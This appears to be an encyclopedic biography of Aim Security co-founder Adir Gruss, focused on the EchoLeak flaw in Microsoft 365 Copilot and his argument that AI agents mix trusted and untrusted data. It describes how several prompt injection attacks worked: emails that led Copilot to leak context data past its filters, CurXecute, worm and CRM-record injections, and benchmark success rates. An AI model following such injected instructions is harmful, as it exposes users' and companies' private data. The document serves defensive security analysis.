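# Adir Gruss, co-founder and CTO of Aim Security

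## From military security research to founding Aim Security

Adir Gruss is an Israeli security researcher who co-founded Aim Security, a Tel Aviv company that sold businesses tools for controlling how they use AI. He was its chief technology officer (CTO) until September 2025, when the Israeli network-security company Cato Networks bought it. Aim became widely known in June 2025 for EchoLeak, a flaw its researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's AI product for office work. Much of the public information about Gruss comes from Matan Getz, his co-founder and Aim's chief executive, and most of the rest comes from Aim's press releases and from investors with a financial interest in his reputation. The spelling of his name also varies. Getz (2025), in *Aim Security is joining Cato Networks!*, spelled it "Gross" under a photograph of the two founders.

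A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that is trained on text and can answer questions and follow instructions in ordinary language. An AI assistant is a product built on an LLM that answers a worker's questions, often by reading the company's emails and files. An AI agent is an LLM-based system that takes actions, such as opening files or running code, to reach a goal. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker places instructions in text that an AI system reads, and the system follows them. The attacker can type the instructions directly into a chat window or, in an indirect attack, hide them in an email, web page or file that the system will read later.

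A guardrail is a check around an AI system that blocks harmful inputs, outputs or actions. Kevin Townsend likened guardrails to filters in SecurityWeek's *Aim Security Raises $18M to Secure Customers’ Implementation of AI Apps* and warned that the ones companies build themselves are unlikely to stop misuse. He wrote that a successful injection might only make a company's chatbot produce hate speech and embarrass the brand, but it might also expose private data, skew the system's later answers or open functions that ordinary users should not reach.

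### Military service, study and Laminar

Gruss and Getz both served in Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals-intelligence and cyber unit, whose veterans have founded many of the country's security companies. According to The Org's *Adir G*, an entry on a website of company organisation charts, Gruss worked in the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) as a security researcher and team leader, as a product manager and as director of a research and development department. The entry gives no dates for these posts, but if it lists the latest first, as career profiles usually do, Gruss moved from looking for exploitable software flaws to managing products and then to running a department.

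In early 2024 Getz told FinSMEs, a website that covers start-up funding, that Gruss had also commanded the IDF's most elite cybersecurity course and taught a generation of leading security professionals there. Getz is the only source for this claim, and he did not name the course or say when Gruss ran it.

How much Gruss worked on AI in the army is harder to establish. Aim's launch announcement of January 2024 credited both founders with having "pioneered" the use of AI and big-data tools in Unit 8200. News sites, including Help Net Security in *Aim Security raises $10 million to unlock the full potential of GenAI* and Jewish Business News in *Founded by IDF cyber Unit 8200 Grad, Aim Security Offers a GenAI*, repeated the phrase almost unchanged and so add no evidence for it. In his early-2024 interview, Getz said that he had built the military's largest defensive AI project. His author biography,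 Dark Reading's *Matan Getz*, credits him alone with it, as deputy chief information security officer (CISO) of the IDF. A few months later, speaking to FinSMEs (2024) again, he said that he and Gruss had worked together on "one of the largest" such projects for Unit 8200. SecurityWeek reported the joint version as fact.

Getz was probably talking about the same project both times. If so, Gruss's part in it is unclear. None of his military job titles on The Org includes AI. His record as a security researcher and manager therefore seems better supported than any claim that he was an early builder of military AI, although pages like The Org's are usually based on what people say about their own careers.

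The description "award-winning security researcher" has a similar weakness. Getz used it in his first FinSMEs interview, and it also appears in ICON's *Aim*, a profile from a Silicon Valley programme for Israeli start-ups that lists Gruss in its Batch 14. Neither names the award. The founders' biographies do mention the Israel Defense Prize, but according to Dark Reading, Getz received it for his own military service. Gruss may well have won an award, perhaps in the army, where many awards are not publicised, but it is undocumented.

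Gruss studied at the Open University of Israel from 2008 to 2013. The university teaches mostly through distance learning, and many of its students work or serve in the military while they study. There is no record of whether Gruss did, and The Org's entry doesn't list his subject or degree.

Gruss's only documented civilian job before Aim was as field CTO of Laminar, a Tel Aviv start-up that sold data security posture management (DSPM). A field CTO normally spends more time with customers than with engineers. They explain to prospective buyers' security staff how the product would work with their systems, help them try it, and tell the developers what buyers keep asking for. The Org says his background is in the technical side of product strategy, of fitting products to customers' systems and of bringing them to market, which fits such a job.

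DSPM is software that finds sensitive data in a company's cloud accounts and shows how it is exposed. Companies easily lose track of such data, as when a developer copies a customer database to test a new feature and leaves the copy in a storage account that nobody watches. According to *Laminar Security*, an online company profile, Laminar's product found stored data across the Amazon, Microsoft and Google clouds and classified it by type. *Data Security Posture Management*, an online seminar from the security-training institute SANS, describes the software's purpose as telling a security team where its data is, what it is, who can access it and where the worst exposures are. Laminar's chief executive, Amit Shaked, called the forgotten copies "shadow data" and argued that companies cannot protect what they cannot see. Aim later made nearly the same argument about AI tools.

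Rubrik, an American data-security company, announced on 8 August 2023 that it had agreed to buy Laminar. It did not disclose the terms (Rubrik, 2023), but Sophie Shulman put the price at $200 million to $250 million in *Laminar*, her report for the Israeli business site CTech. Gruss had probably left by then, since his own company existed by mid-2022. The dates of his job at Laminar are undocumented, but Shaked and Oran Avraham founded the company only in 2020, according to *Laminar Security*, so he could have worked there full-time for two years or so at most. Getz, his business partner, told FinSMEs that Gruss "pioneered the DSPM market" as a senior employee at Laminar, but offered nothing specific to support the claim.

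### Founding the company with Getz

Aim Security began as Haka Security. Israel's Companies Registrar recorded its incorporation on 1 June 2022, according to the profile *Aim Security* on the start-up database Startupim. Haka remained the company's legal name for some time. *Aim Security Ltd*, an entry in Preqin's database for investors, lists it as "Haka Security Ltd. doing business as Aim Security". The date of the name change and the reason for it are not public. Getz later wrote that the first software engineers joined in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT.

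Getz had a background in running an organisation's computer systems. He had gone through Talpiot, the IDF's training programme for future technical leaders, and had served as chief information officer in Unit 8200, where he led a division of 150 engineers. Getz (2024) wrote in *Introducing Aim* that his aim there was to open the organisation's data to everyone who worked in it, using technologies that were new at the time. An AI assistant that reads a company's files offers much the same access, with the same risk that people see what they should not. Gruss brought an attacker's view of systems and experience selling a data-security product to large companies. Getz called him a genius who likes to break things and then build them better.

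Most sources date the company to 2022, including Jewish Business News on the day of the public launch, SiliconANGLE's *Israeli startup Aim Security raises $18M to bolster generative AI security* (2024) that June, and Globes' *Cato Networks buys Israeli GenAI co Aim Security* (2025) when Cato bought it. Getz, however, told FinSMEs in 2024 that he had co-founded Aim "in 2023" with Gruss. In an earlier interview with the same site, at the start of 2024, he spoke of what Aim had achieved in under a year since its founding, which also suggests 2023. SecurityWeek gave 2023 as well. Shulman's report on the sale, CTech's *Cyber unicorn Cato acquires Aim Security for $350 million*, described the company in September 2025 as two and a half years old, which would put its founding in early 2023.

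The registry date establishes when the company legally came into existence, and Getz's recollection about its engineers in November 2022 is hard to reconcile with a founding in 2023. He may have been counting from when he and Gruss committed themselves to AI. In his 2025 post, he recalled that customers' reactions after ChatGPT's release had convinced them that a fundamental shift was under way, which sounds as if they made the decision when the company already had staff. However, in *Introducing Aim*, he wrote that the two had seen the importance of securing AI "years ago". Nobody has said publicly what Haka Security meant to sell, so it is only a guess that the company changed course in 2023. A later starting date also makes the company's growth look faster. The January 2024 founding date that *Aim Security* shows alongside the registry data is the month of the public launch.

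The war between Israel and Hamas broke out in October 2023, while Gruss and Getz were preparing for that launch. Ofer Schreiber, a partner at the investment firm YL Ventures, wrote in a post introducing the company, *Ushering in the Next Revolution* (2024), that almost the entire company, including both founders, reported for reserve duty and kept the business going at the same time. Most of the staff came from Israeli intelligence units, and Schreiber credited the founders' reputation in those units with helping them recruit.

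### What Aim sold

Aim's product dealt with generative AI, which produces text, images or code. The launch announcement, printed by Help Net Security, distinguished three categories: employees' use of public tools such as ChatGPT, AI assistants that connect to a company's internal data, and AI applications that a company builds itself. Each exposes a business in a different way, and Aim offered to cover all three with one product.

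Employees can expose company data by typing it into public AI tools. Someone who pastes a customer list or source code into a chatbot has sent it outside the company, and the chatbot's maker may use it to train future models. Security staff often do not know this has happened, because they have never approved the tool or even heard of it. The industry calls such unapproved tools "shadow AI", and SecurityWeek's report on the launch, *Aim Security Raises $10M to Tackle Shadow AI*, focused on them. Aim's software showed a security team in real time which AI applications employees and developers were using, and raised an alert when someone entered sensitive data into an LLM, according to Getz. This resembles what Laminar did for forgotten data in the cloud, finding what nobody was watching and showing what was at risk.

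Companies already had data loss prevention (DLP) software, which scans outgoing files and messages for things like card numbers. Getz argued to FinSMEs that the established DLP products could not see or analyse individual prompts, the messages that people write to an AI system. He was selling a competing product, but the gap he described is plausible, because an employee can reveal a secret in a chat without sending a file or using words that match a known pattern. In the first FinSMEs interview, Sarah Hendrickson, the CISO of the American health company Cerebral, said that Aim had helped her team verify that sensitive data was not leaking to public AI tools and had given staff a safe alternative to them.

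AI assistants make badly kept file permissions more harmful. In an ordinary office system, each folder has a list of people who may open it, and errors in these lists do limited harm because few employees go looking for files they have no reason to know about. An assistant that searches everything at once can turn up a salary spreadsheet in reply to an innocent question. According to the launch announcement, these products may "flatten the authorization layer", meaning that limits on who may see what stop working. Aim offered to detect such unauthorised access. Gruss's earlier work at Laminar also centred on who could reach which data.

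Outsiders can attack the applications that companies build themselves, such as customer chatbots, with prompt injection or a jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets an AI system past its guardrails. To protect these applications, Aim sold what *Aim Security* lists as an "AI Firewall" for internal applications and agents. It also sold AI security posture management, which checks AI projects for weaknesses during development and whose name adapts the term for what Laminar sold. CTech reported that by 2025 Aim was also offering to secure employees' use of AI agents and of AI coding tools such as Cursor.

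Schreiber, whose firm had invested in Aim, called the result the industry's first holistic security platform for every use of generative AI. In the same post, he conceded that many other teams were working on the problem. One of them was Prompt Security, which two other Israeli founders started in August 2023. According to CTech's *Five leading Israeli GenAI startups that raised funding in H1 2024* (2024), Prompt Security's product inspected every prompt and response, blocked harmful content and gave managers an overview of the AI tools in use. As described, the two products overlapped heavily. Getz went further than Schreiber in 2025, writing that Aim had "pioneered the term AI Security", but he gave no date or document to support the claim.

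Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the software worked. Aim named some customers, including the lender Finance of America, the investment firm MIO Partners and Mitsubishi. Several of their security chiefs praised the software in Aim's announcements, but Aim chose which endorsements to publish. Getz told FinSMEs in 2024 that the platform served thousands of employees and that Aim had "hundreds of customers, prospects and partners", a figure that does not show how many were paying.

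### Two rounds of funding

Aim operated without publicity until 31 January 2024, when it announced that it had raised $10 million in seed funding. YL Ventures, which specialises in cybersecurity start-ups, led the round. CTech's *Aim Security raises $10 million to secure GenAI enterprise adoption* listed the other participants as the fund CCL (Cyber Club London), the founders of the cloud-security company Wiz, and individual investors from Google, Proofpoint and Palo Alto Networks. Getz told FinSMEs that the investors included the firm Operator Partners, Wiz's chief executive Assaf Rappaport, and Shmil Levy, a founding partner of Sequoia's Israeli branch. Aim had been employing engineers for over a year by then, so some of the money may have arrived well before the announcement.

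YL Ventures provided contacts as well as money. Schreiber wrote that the founders held calls with many CISOs in the firm's network and quickly adapted their plans in response, and that Aim had customers before it launched. As evidence of a large market, the launch announcement cited a 2023 McKinsey survey in which a third of respondents were regularly using generative AI in at least one part of their business. SecurityWeek was more cautious, writing that Aim and its investors were betting on a lucrative market.

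Aim Security raised its second round, an $18 million Series A, on 17 June 2024, bringing its total funding to $28 million. CTech's *Aim Security closes $18 million Series A to secure GenAI enterprise adoption* reported that Canaan Partners, an American venture capital firm, led the round and that YL Ventures invested again. In its press release, Aim Security called this one of the fastest Series A rounds in the history of cybersecurity. That claim depends on counting from the public launch four and a half months earlier, since the company had been incorporated as Haka Security two years before the round.

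Canaan partner Joydeep Bhattacharyya praised the company's "impressive revenue growth" in the release, but neither he nor Aim published a revenue figure. Getz told FinSMEs that Aim would use the new money to develop the product and sell it around the world.

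## Aim Labs and the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot

On 11 June 2025, a year after its Series A, Aim publicly launched a research division, Aim Labs, and published its findings on EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. The flaw allowed an outsider to steal a business's private data by sending a single email to an employee who used Copilot.

### Who did the research

In its press release, Aim Security said that former Google leaders and alumni of Unit 8200 led Aim Labs, which Cato later renamed Cato AI Labs. Aim named only one of them, Itay Ravia, the head of the lab. Ravia also signed the technical report on the flaw, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (2025). According to his biography there, he graduated from Talpiot, like Getz, and is a former director of research in Unit 8200. The biography lists no job at Google, and Aim did not identify the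 former Google leaders.

Aim quoted Ravia and Getz in the press release but did not mention Gruss. The best evidence of his role is *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (2025) by Sharon Goldman, a Fortune reporter to whom Aim gave the story before publication. She reported that Gruss and his fellow researchers had spent about three months reverse engineering Copilot, or working out how it functions without access to its design. They wanted to find out whether AI assistants had weaknesses like those that let attackers take over people's devices in the 1990s, and then to build guardrails against them.

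If Goldman's paraphrase is accurate, Gruss did some of the research himself. How much is unknown, because neither he nor Ravia said who found which part of the flaw. When Gruss told Goldman what "we found", he may have been speaking for his company. No source describes him as head of Aim Labs. Ravia may well have reported to him, since research heads at small companies often report to the CTO, but no source confirms this.

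Gruss's role as a spokesman is much clearer. He answered questions from Fortune and Cybersecurity Dive, and the German technology site heise online repeated his Fortune comments in *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents*.

The research was well under way before Aim Labs had a public name. Aim reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025. Gruss told Goldman that in earlier work on AI coding agents, the team had also run malicious code on developers' machines.

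### How the attack worked

When an employee asks Copilot a question, it searches their mailbox, stored documents, internal websites and chat history, and passes whatever seems relevant to an LLM together with the question. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Only people inside the organisation can use Copilot, but anyone can email them, and Copilot searches those emails too.

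In an EchoLeak attack, the attacker sent an employee an email containing instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot about something at work, Copilot retrieved the email along with the company's own documents. The LLM followed the email's instructions and picked out sensitive information, which left the company when Copilot answered. The employee did not have to click on anything and could not tell from the answer that Copilot had used the email.

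The attacker could obtain anything in the model's context, which is all the text the model can draw on when it writes an answer. Ravia listed the whole chat history, the files Copilot had fetched, and details such as the names of the user and the organisation. Copilot could fetch only what the employee was allowed to open. Any one conversation would contain much less than everything a company stores, but the exposed data could add up to a great deal over weeks of ordinary use.

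Microsoft had anticipated attacks of this kind and built several defences, including a filter meant to catch malicious instructions before they reached the model. Aim's researchers got past every defence in their way by combining a weakness in the AI with ordinary software flaws. Ravia thought such filters are weakened by a shortage of real attacks to train them on.

Gruss proposed the term "LLM scope violation" for what happened inside Copilot. He defined it as a case where an attacker's instructions, arriving in untrusted text, make an LLM use trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. He compared it to an older security problem involving programs that run with more rights than the person who starts them. These programs need the extra rights for tasks ordinary users may not perform, such as updating the protected file that holds everyone's passwords. If a low-privilege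 program can trick one of them into opening protected files, it in effect gains the other program's rights. In EchoLeak, the outsider's email was like the low-privilege program, and the LLM, which could see the company's data, was like the high-privilege one.

Ravia accepted that EchoLeak was an indirect prompt injection but argued that the label was too broad to help defenders. He pointed to the buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data into an area of memory than that area can hold. Once engineers had a separate name for overflows in the stack, one part of memory, they could develop a specific defence against them.

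Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, disagreed in a blog post that reused Ravia's title, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (2025). He wrote that this was not a new pattern and did not need its own name. He attributed it to a long-standing limitation of LLMs, which cannot take into account where each piece of text came from once they start processing it.

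Willison seems right about the cause. The new term could still help defenders focus on which data an answer draws on and on whose behalf, rather than on whether an email looks malicious. Aim also had a commercial reason to present the problem as new. In *EchoLeak*, its question-and-answer page about the flaw, the company said that existing public guardrails did not stop scope violations and that Aim Labs had developed one that did.

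### Whether it was the first zero-click attack

A zero-click attack works without the victim clicking or opening anything. The best-known examples are on mobile phones, which spyware has infected through messages their owners never opened. Gruss told Goldman that his team had found the equivalent for AI agents, and Aim called EchoLeak the first attack of its kind.

The comparison with phones is not exact, because EchoLeak depended on the victim using Copilot after the email arrived. In their case study, *EchoLeak* (2025), Pavan Reddy and Aditya Gujral of George Washington University explicitly assume that the victim at least occasionally asks Copilot something during normal work. TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot targeted in first “zero-click” attack on an AI agent* accurately described the theft as needing "(almost)" no user interaction. Gruss exaggerated when he told Cybersecurity Dive that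 it worked "without requiring any user interaction whatsoever".

"Zero-click" is still a reasonable description. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) explains that, for AI systems, the term means the recipient need not open an attachment or follow a link, but the application must still retrieve and process the attacker's text. Copilot is made for answering questions, so security training can't teach people to avoid asking them. Reprompt, a later attack on Copilot, instead needed one click on a link but, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Reprompt*, no question from the user.

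The word "first" is harder to defend. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi had already used "zero-click" in the title of a 2024 paper, *Here Comes the AI Worm*, which the survey *SoK* (2024) cites. They built a self-copying prompt, Morris-II, and tested it on an AI email assistant loaded with 2,000 messages from 20 Enron employees. A poisoned message could make the assistant repeat the instructions in new emails and add private data to them. In one configuration, about one in five of the generated messages compromised another assistant. The tests ran in a controlled system, so they do not contradict a claim about commercial products.

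Michael Bargury's work is a more serious challenge, because he attacked Microsoft 365 Copilot itself. Bargury, a former Microsoft security architect, is co-founder and CTO of Zenity, another AI security company. He demonstrated his attacks in August 2024 at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas. Several required access to someone's email account, as Sage Lazzaro reported for Fortune in *Microsoft’s AI Copilot can be weaponized as an ‘automated phishing machine’* (2024), but others did not. In one of these, the attacker only had to email false bank details to an employee, who might then ask Copilot where to send a payment and be given the attacker's account details.

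A few days later Bargury wrote in Zenity Labs' *Copilot Vulnerable to RCE* (2024) that an outsider could take full control of a user's Copilot by sending one email, which the victim did not have to open. He had also shown Copilot finding and leaking sensitive data. The attacker had to guess roughly what the victim would ask, but Bargury considered this very easy because Microsoft suggests questions to users, starting with a request to summarise their email. If Gruss's three months of work led up to the discovery in January, his team began in about October 2024, when all of this was already public.

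Aim Security addressed such comparisons without naming Bargury. It wrote that earlier attacks had worked only when the user explicitly pointed a chatbot to malicious material, or had severely restricted what data could be extracted, while EchoLeak had neither limit.

The first half of that reply does not fit Bargury's attack very well, because someone who asks for a summary of their email has not pointed Copilot to any particular message. EchoLeak also depended on what the victim asked, since Copilot had to treat the attacker's email as relevant to the question. Ravia reported, however, that questions on various topics would bring the email up. The two attacks differ in degree here. The second half of Aim's reply may be stronger, because Bargury did not say how much data his method could extract.

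Aim called EchoLeak the first zero-click attack on a widely used generative AI product to depend on an AI weakness, need no specific user behaviour and not restrict what could leak. The claim is defensible only with all those conditions, but Aim's headlines were broader. Many readers saw only the short version, as in Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, which announced "a world first".

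Outside opinion is divided on how new EchoLeak was. Reddy and Gujral accepted that it was the first real-world case in a product in general use, but they relied heavily on Aim's own report. They also contrasted it with earlier attacks that had caused no confirmed breaches, although EchoLeak had caused none either. Willison called it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, placed both the email worm and an August 2024 email attack on Copilot before EchoLeak in their chronology, though their co-author Ben Nassi had helped create the worm.

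### Disclosure and repair

Aim found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to the Microsoft Security Response Center. According to Gruss, Microsoft tried to fix it in April but found more security problems around it in May. Microsoft finished the fix on its own servers that month, so customers had nothing to install. Aim withheld its research until the fix was complete. Gruss told Goldman that he hoped publication would make other companies with similar products "wake up".

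Microsoft published the flaw as CVE-2025-32711 on 11 June, the same day as Aim. The number comes from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue of known security flaws. *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry by the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE, lists the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10, which counts as critical. The US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, according to Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025).

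Such disagreements are not unusual. A year later, The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) described SearchLeak, a Copilot flaw that needed one click. Microsoft and the US database gave that flaw different scores too.

In calculating the 7.5 score, the database's analysts rated EchoLeak as needing no action from the victim, which supports Aim's term "zero-click". They rated the harm to confidentiality as high and the harm to integrity as zero, which contradicts Aim's claim of a "complete compromise of Copilot data integrity". In security, integrity means that nobody has altered the data, and EchoLeak exposed data without changing it.

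Gruss complained to Goldman that the five months Microsoft took were "on the (very) high side of something like this". Many security researchers give a company about 90 days before they publish, so his complaint was reasonable by that standard, although the repair in May brings the true figure closer to four months. He attributed the delay to the flaw's novelty, saying it took time to involve the right Microsoft teams and teach them about the problem and its remedies. He said Microsoft had told Aim that the finding was "super groundbreaking".

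The flaw's unfamiliarity can only partly explain the delay. Bargury had already reported email attacks on the same product, and in August 2024 Zenity Labs described Microsoft's response team and internal security staff as highly engaged. The first repair was also incomplete, which suggests that the flaw was difficult to fix. Microsoft's statement to Fortune did not address the delay.

In that statement, a Microsoft spokesperson thanked Aim for reporting the issue "so it could be addressed before our customers were impacted". Gruss told Cybersecurity Dive that there was no evidence that anyone had targeted customers. The US cybersecurity agency CISA lists exploitation as "none" in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711*, a copy of the public record. These statements probably all rest on Microsoft's own checks. Bargury had complained in 2024 that Copilot was a black box, which customers could not monitor properly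 without buying another Microsoft product. Probably nobody used EchoLeak against a real company, but outsiders have no good way to confirm this.

Aim contradicted itself about whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia wrote that, as far as the team knew, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack, but Aim said on its question-and-answer page that organisations could configure Copilot to ignore external emails. Gruss was more careful, saying that Copilot's default configuration had left most organisations at risk. Reddy and Gujral mention reports that Microsoft added options for restricting external messages as part of its repairs. Ravia may therefore have been describing Copilot before that change, while Aim described it afterwards on the page.

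### CurXecute

Aim Labs got a much faster response from the makers of Cursor, an AI coding tool. The lab had found a flaw, CurXecute (CVE-2025-54135), that let an outsider's text run commands on a programmer's computer without approval once Cursor's AI agent had read it. Ofir Abu, a researcher at the lab, described the flaw on 1 August 2025 in *When Public Prompts Turn Into Local Shells*. He wrote that Aim had reported it on 7 July and that Cursor's developers had added a patch to their code the next day. SecurityWeek's *Several Vulnerabilities Patched in AI Code Editor Cursor* credited the discovery to Aim Labs, gave its severity as 8.6 and confirmed that version 1.3 fixed it.

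## Gruss's argument that AI agents share a basic design flaw

Gruss argued that EchoLeak resulted from a general weakness in how developers build AI agents. The main record of this argument is his June 2025 interview with Goldman for Fortune. It covers only attacks on AI agents and how to prevent them.

### Why one flaw would affect many agents

Gruss said that agents handle trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process", which he called the basic design flaw. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, a 2025 paper by Costa, Köpf and other Microsoft researchers, describes how this happens. An application gives the LLM the developer's instructions, the user's request and a list of tools. When the LLM calls a tool, such as one that reads email, the application runs it and adds the result to the conversation. The LLM then reads the whole conversation again and chooses the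 next step. An outsider's email therefore sits in the same text as the user's request and can change what the agent does next. Gruss compared such an agent to a person who does everything he reads and would be "very easy to manipulate".

Gruss's biggest concern was that the flaw could extend beyond Copilot to Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for business agents, and to tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). MCP is Anthropic's standard for connecting AI assistants to other applications. Each connection makes an agent more useful, but it may also give outsiders another place to leave text for the agent to read.

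Later tests support him on this point. In *AgentRedBench*, Dingeto and Leeney (2026) built imitations of 24 business services, including Gmail and Salesforce, and used them to test agents based on eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to update a customer's record and email a summary to the account manager. An attacker has added a line to the record claiming that such summaries now go to a compliance address, and the agent sends the summary there. Without a guardrail, the attacks' success rate ranged from 32% against Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 81% against Gemini 3 Flash.

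Dingeto and Leeney treat these rates as upper bounds because they used one of the tested models to pre-filter the scenarios. They work for StackOne, a company that sells software in this field, and they did not test Agentforce itself. Still, the attacks worked on every company's models and across many kinds of service, as one would expect if Gruss is right. Two types of attack almost never worked, because the user had set an explicit limit, such as updating only one field. The danger was greatest when the user's request left room for interpretation.

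Aim's CurXecute finding, published seven weeks after the interview, showed a similar weakness in a coding agent. The later Copilot flaws Reprompt and SearchLeak are weaker evidence for Gruss's point that an agent can go wrong merely by reading, because both needed a click from the victim.

### The comparison with the 1990s

Gruss told Goldman that the same basic kind of problem had already caused "20, 30 years of suffering" in ordinary software and was "happening all over again now with AI". He did not name the 1990s flaws he had in mind, but two well-known kinds fit his description. In a buffer overflow, excess data can end up where the computer reads its next instruction. In SQL injection, a website pastes a visitor's text into a database command, so the visitor can write part of the command.

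David C calls the comparison between prompt injection and SQL injection dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), although prompt injection at first looks like another case of a computer treating data as instructions. Programmers can prevent SQL injection completely by fixing the command first and sending the visitor's text separately, so that the database can never read that text as a command. An LLM doesn't separate commands from data in this way. It predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. David C concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection the way they can SQL injection.

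David C prefers to call an LLM an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that an attacker tricks into misusing its rights, much like the program in Gruss's explanation of "LLM scope violation". David C adds that programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but can only reduce the risk and limit the damage with an LLM.

The history of the buffer overflow better supports Gruss's comparison. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) point out in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* that computers were also designed to keep instructions and data in the same memory. Chip makers did not add a way to mark parts of memory as non-executable until 2003, and attackers soon found ways round that too. Pant and colleagues estimate that mature, layered defences took about three decades to develop after the problem was discovered,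 which agrees with Gruss's "20, 30 years".

The comparison breaks down because databases and agents use data differently. A database never needs to run a customer's name as a command, so a rule against doing so removes no useful function. But people often want an agent to act on what it reads, such as when they ask it to complete the tasks on a to-do list. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a defence must therefore first find the instructions inside the data and then decide which of them the agent should follow.

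Pant and colleagues tried to prove the diagnosis mathematically. Suppose someone sees only the model's internal representation of a text and has to guess whether it came from a trusted or an untrusted source. If the two are equally likely, the lowest possible error rate is ½(1 − TV). TV, the total variation distance, is 1 when trusted and untrusted text never produce the same representations and 0 when they produce each representation equally often. Any overlap makes some mistakes unavoidable. Untrusted text also feeds into the calculations that decide what the agent does, and training can cover only a limited number of the ways to phrase an attack. Pant and colleagues conclude that no defence that works purely inside such a model can guarantee perfect protection.

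The proof is less decisive than it sounds because it assumes that the two kinds of text overlap in the model's later, more processed representations, as they do in individual words. Measurements on a small Llama model fit that assumption. The two kinds of text moved apart in the early layers and then partly back together, without separating fully. The argument about training shows that nobody can certify a model as safe from its training alone, but it does not show that attackers will succeed. In the paper's experiment, two small models refused the harmful request under all five attack techniques. The proof supports Gruss's view that the weakness lies in the design, but it cannot be used to predict how often an attack on a company will work.

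### Guardrails as a short-term remedy

Gruss thought the problem could be handled with ad hoc controls or with a new design that separates trusted instructions from untrusted data more clearly. The redesign could be in the models, which would learn to tell the two apart, or in the applications around them, which could impose mandatory guardrails on every agent. Aim was offering clients interim protection, so Gruss had a commercial interest in both the warning and the short-term remedy. The NCSC, which sells no such product, independently supports his diagnosis, but the evidence on guardrails is mixed.

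The most direct challenge comes from OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026). OpenAI wrote that "AI firewalling", in which a filter sorts incoming text into harmless and malicious, does not usually catch fully developed attacks. It did not mention Aim, which sold a product called an AI Firewall. OpenAI's example was an email that looks like an ordinary follow-up about a restructuring and asks the reader's assistant to submit an employee's details to a "compliance validation system". Outside researchers had reported this attack on ChatGPT in 2025, and in testing it worked half the time. The email contains no crude command to ignore previous instructions, so a filter would have to detect a lie, often without the facts that would expose it.

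Dingeto and Leeney had much better results with their own small filter, which checks what a service returns before the agent reads it. It lowered the success rate of attacks by 75 to 77 percentage points on three models and raised no false alarms on genuine harmless data. They also report that the attacks in their test shared recognisable features, such as mentions of audit logs. The filter held up against attacks it had not seen in training, written by other companies' models, but an attacker who deliberately avoids those features might do better.

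Guardrails also differ greatly in quality. In tests of its Chrome browser agent, Anthropic measured an attack success rate of 8.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 alone. Its older safeguards lowered the rate only to 7.6%, while improved ones lowered it to 1.4%. A buyer could easily have paid for something like the older set and gained almost nothing. David C advises companies to beware of any product whose maker claims it can "stop" prompt injection and to prefer suppliers who can explain how they reduce it. His warning applies to Aim, which had claimed to have a guardrail that stopped scope violations.

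### Training models to resist

Models have improved a great deal since Gruss's interview, and Claude Opus 5 is no longer much like his person who does everything he reads. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, published in July, gives results on a set of 1,130 attacks. The attacks came from a competition run by the security company Gray Swan, and British and American government institutes helped build the set. A single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of success. The figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were 3.1% and 20.0%.

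The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Anthropic's model succeeded in 129 browser scenarios when one safeguard checked incoming text and another blocked dangerous actions. Without these safeguards, the success rate was 3.7%. This supports Gruss's case for guardrails, provided the model itself is already hard to fool. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of Anthropic's next system card, reports that resistance improved again in September.

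These figures come from a company testing its own products, and the comparison with rivals is imperfect because their models may have had extra protection that Claude lacked. Anthropic warned that fixed collections of known attacks can give "a false sense of security" because a real attacker adapts. Dingeto and Leeney had an LLM write a new attack for each run and revise it after failures, which may partly explain why attacks succeeded about a third of the time even against the most resistant model they tested. Not all companies publish comparable numbers. VentureBeat noted that Google described Gemini 3 as having "increased resistance to prompt injections" without giving absolute success rates.

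OpenAI wrote in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The company had trained an LLM to attack the agent in its Atlas browser. In one test, the attacking LLM planted an email in a user's inbox, and when the user asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI then trained the agent to resist the attacks it had found, and it expects to repeat this process for years.

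Simon Willison (2026), who had disputed Aim's claim to have found a new kind of attack, accepted in June that training appears to make attacks much harder. He still advised against using an agent where a successful attack could do irreversible damage, because a cleverer attack could still succeed after 6,000 failed attempts. His advice fits the evidence better than either Gruss's alarm or the zero result in Anthropic's browser test. A 2% risk may be tolerable for an agent that sorts newsletters, but not for one that can send payments.

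### Separating instructions from data

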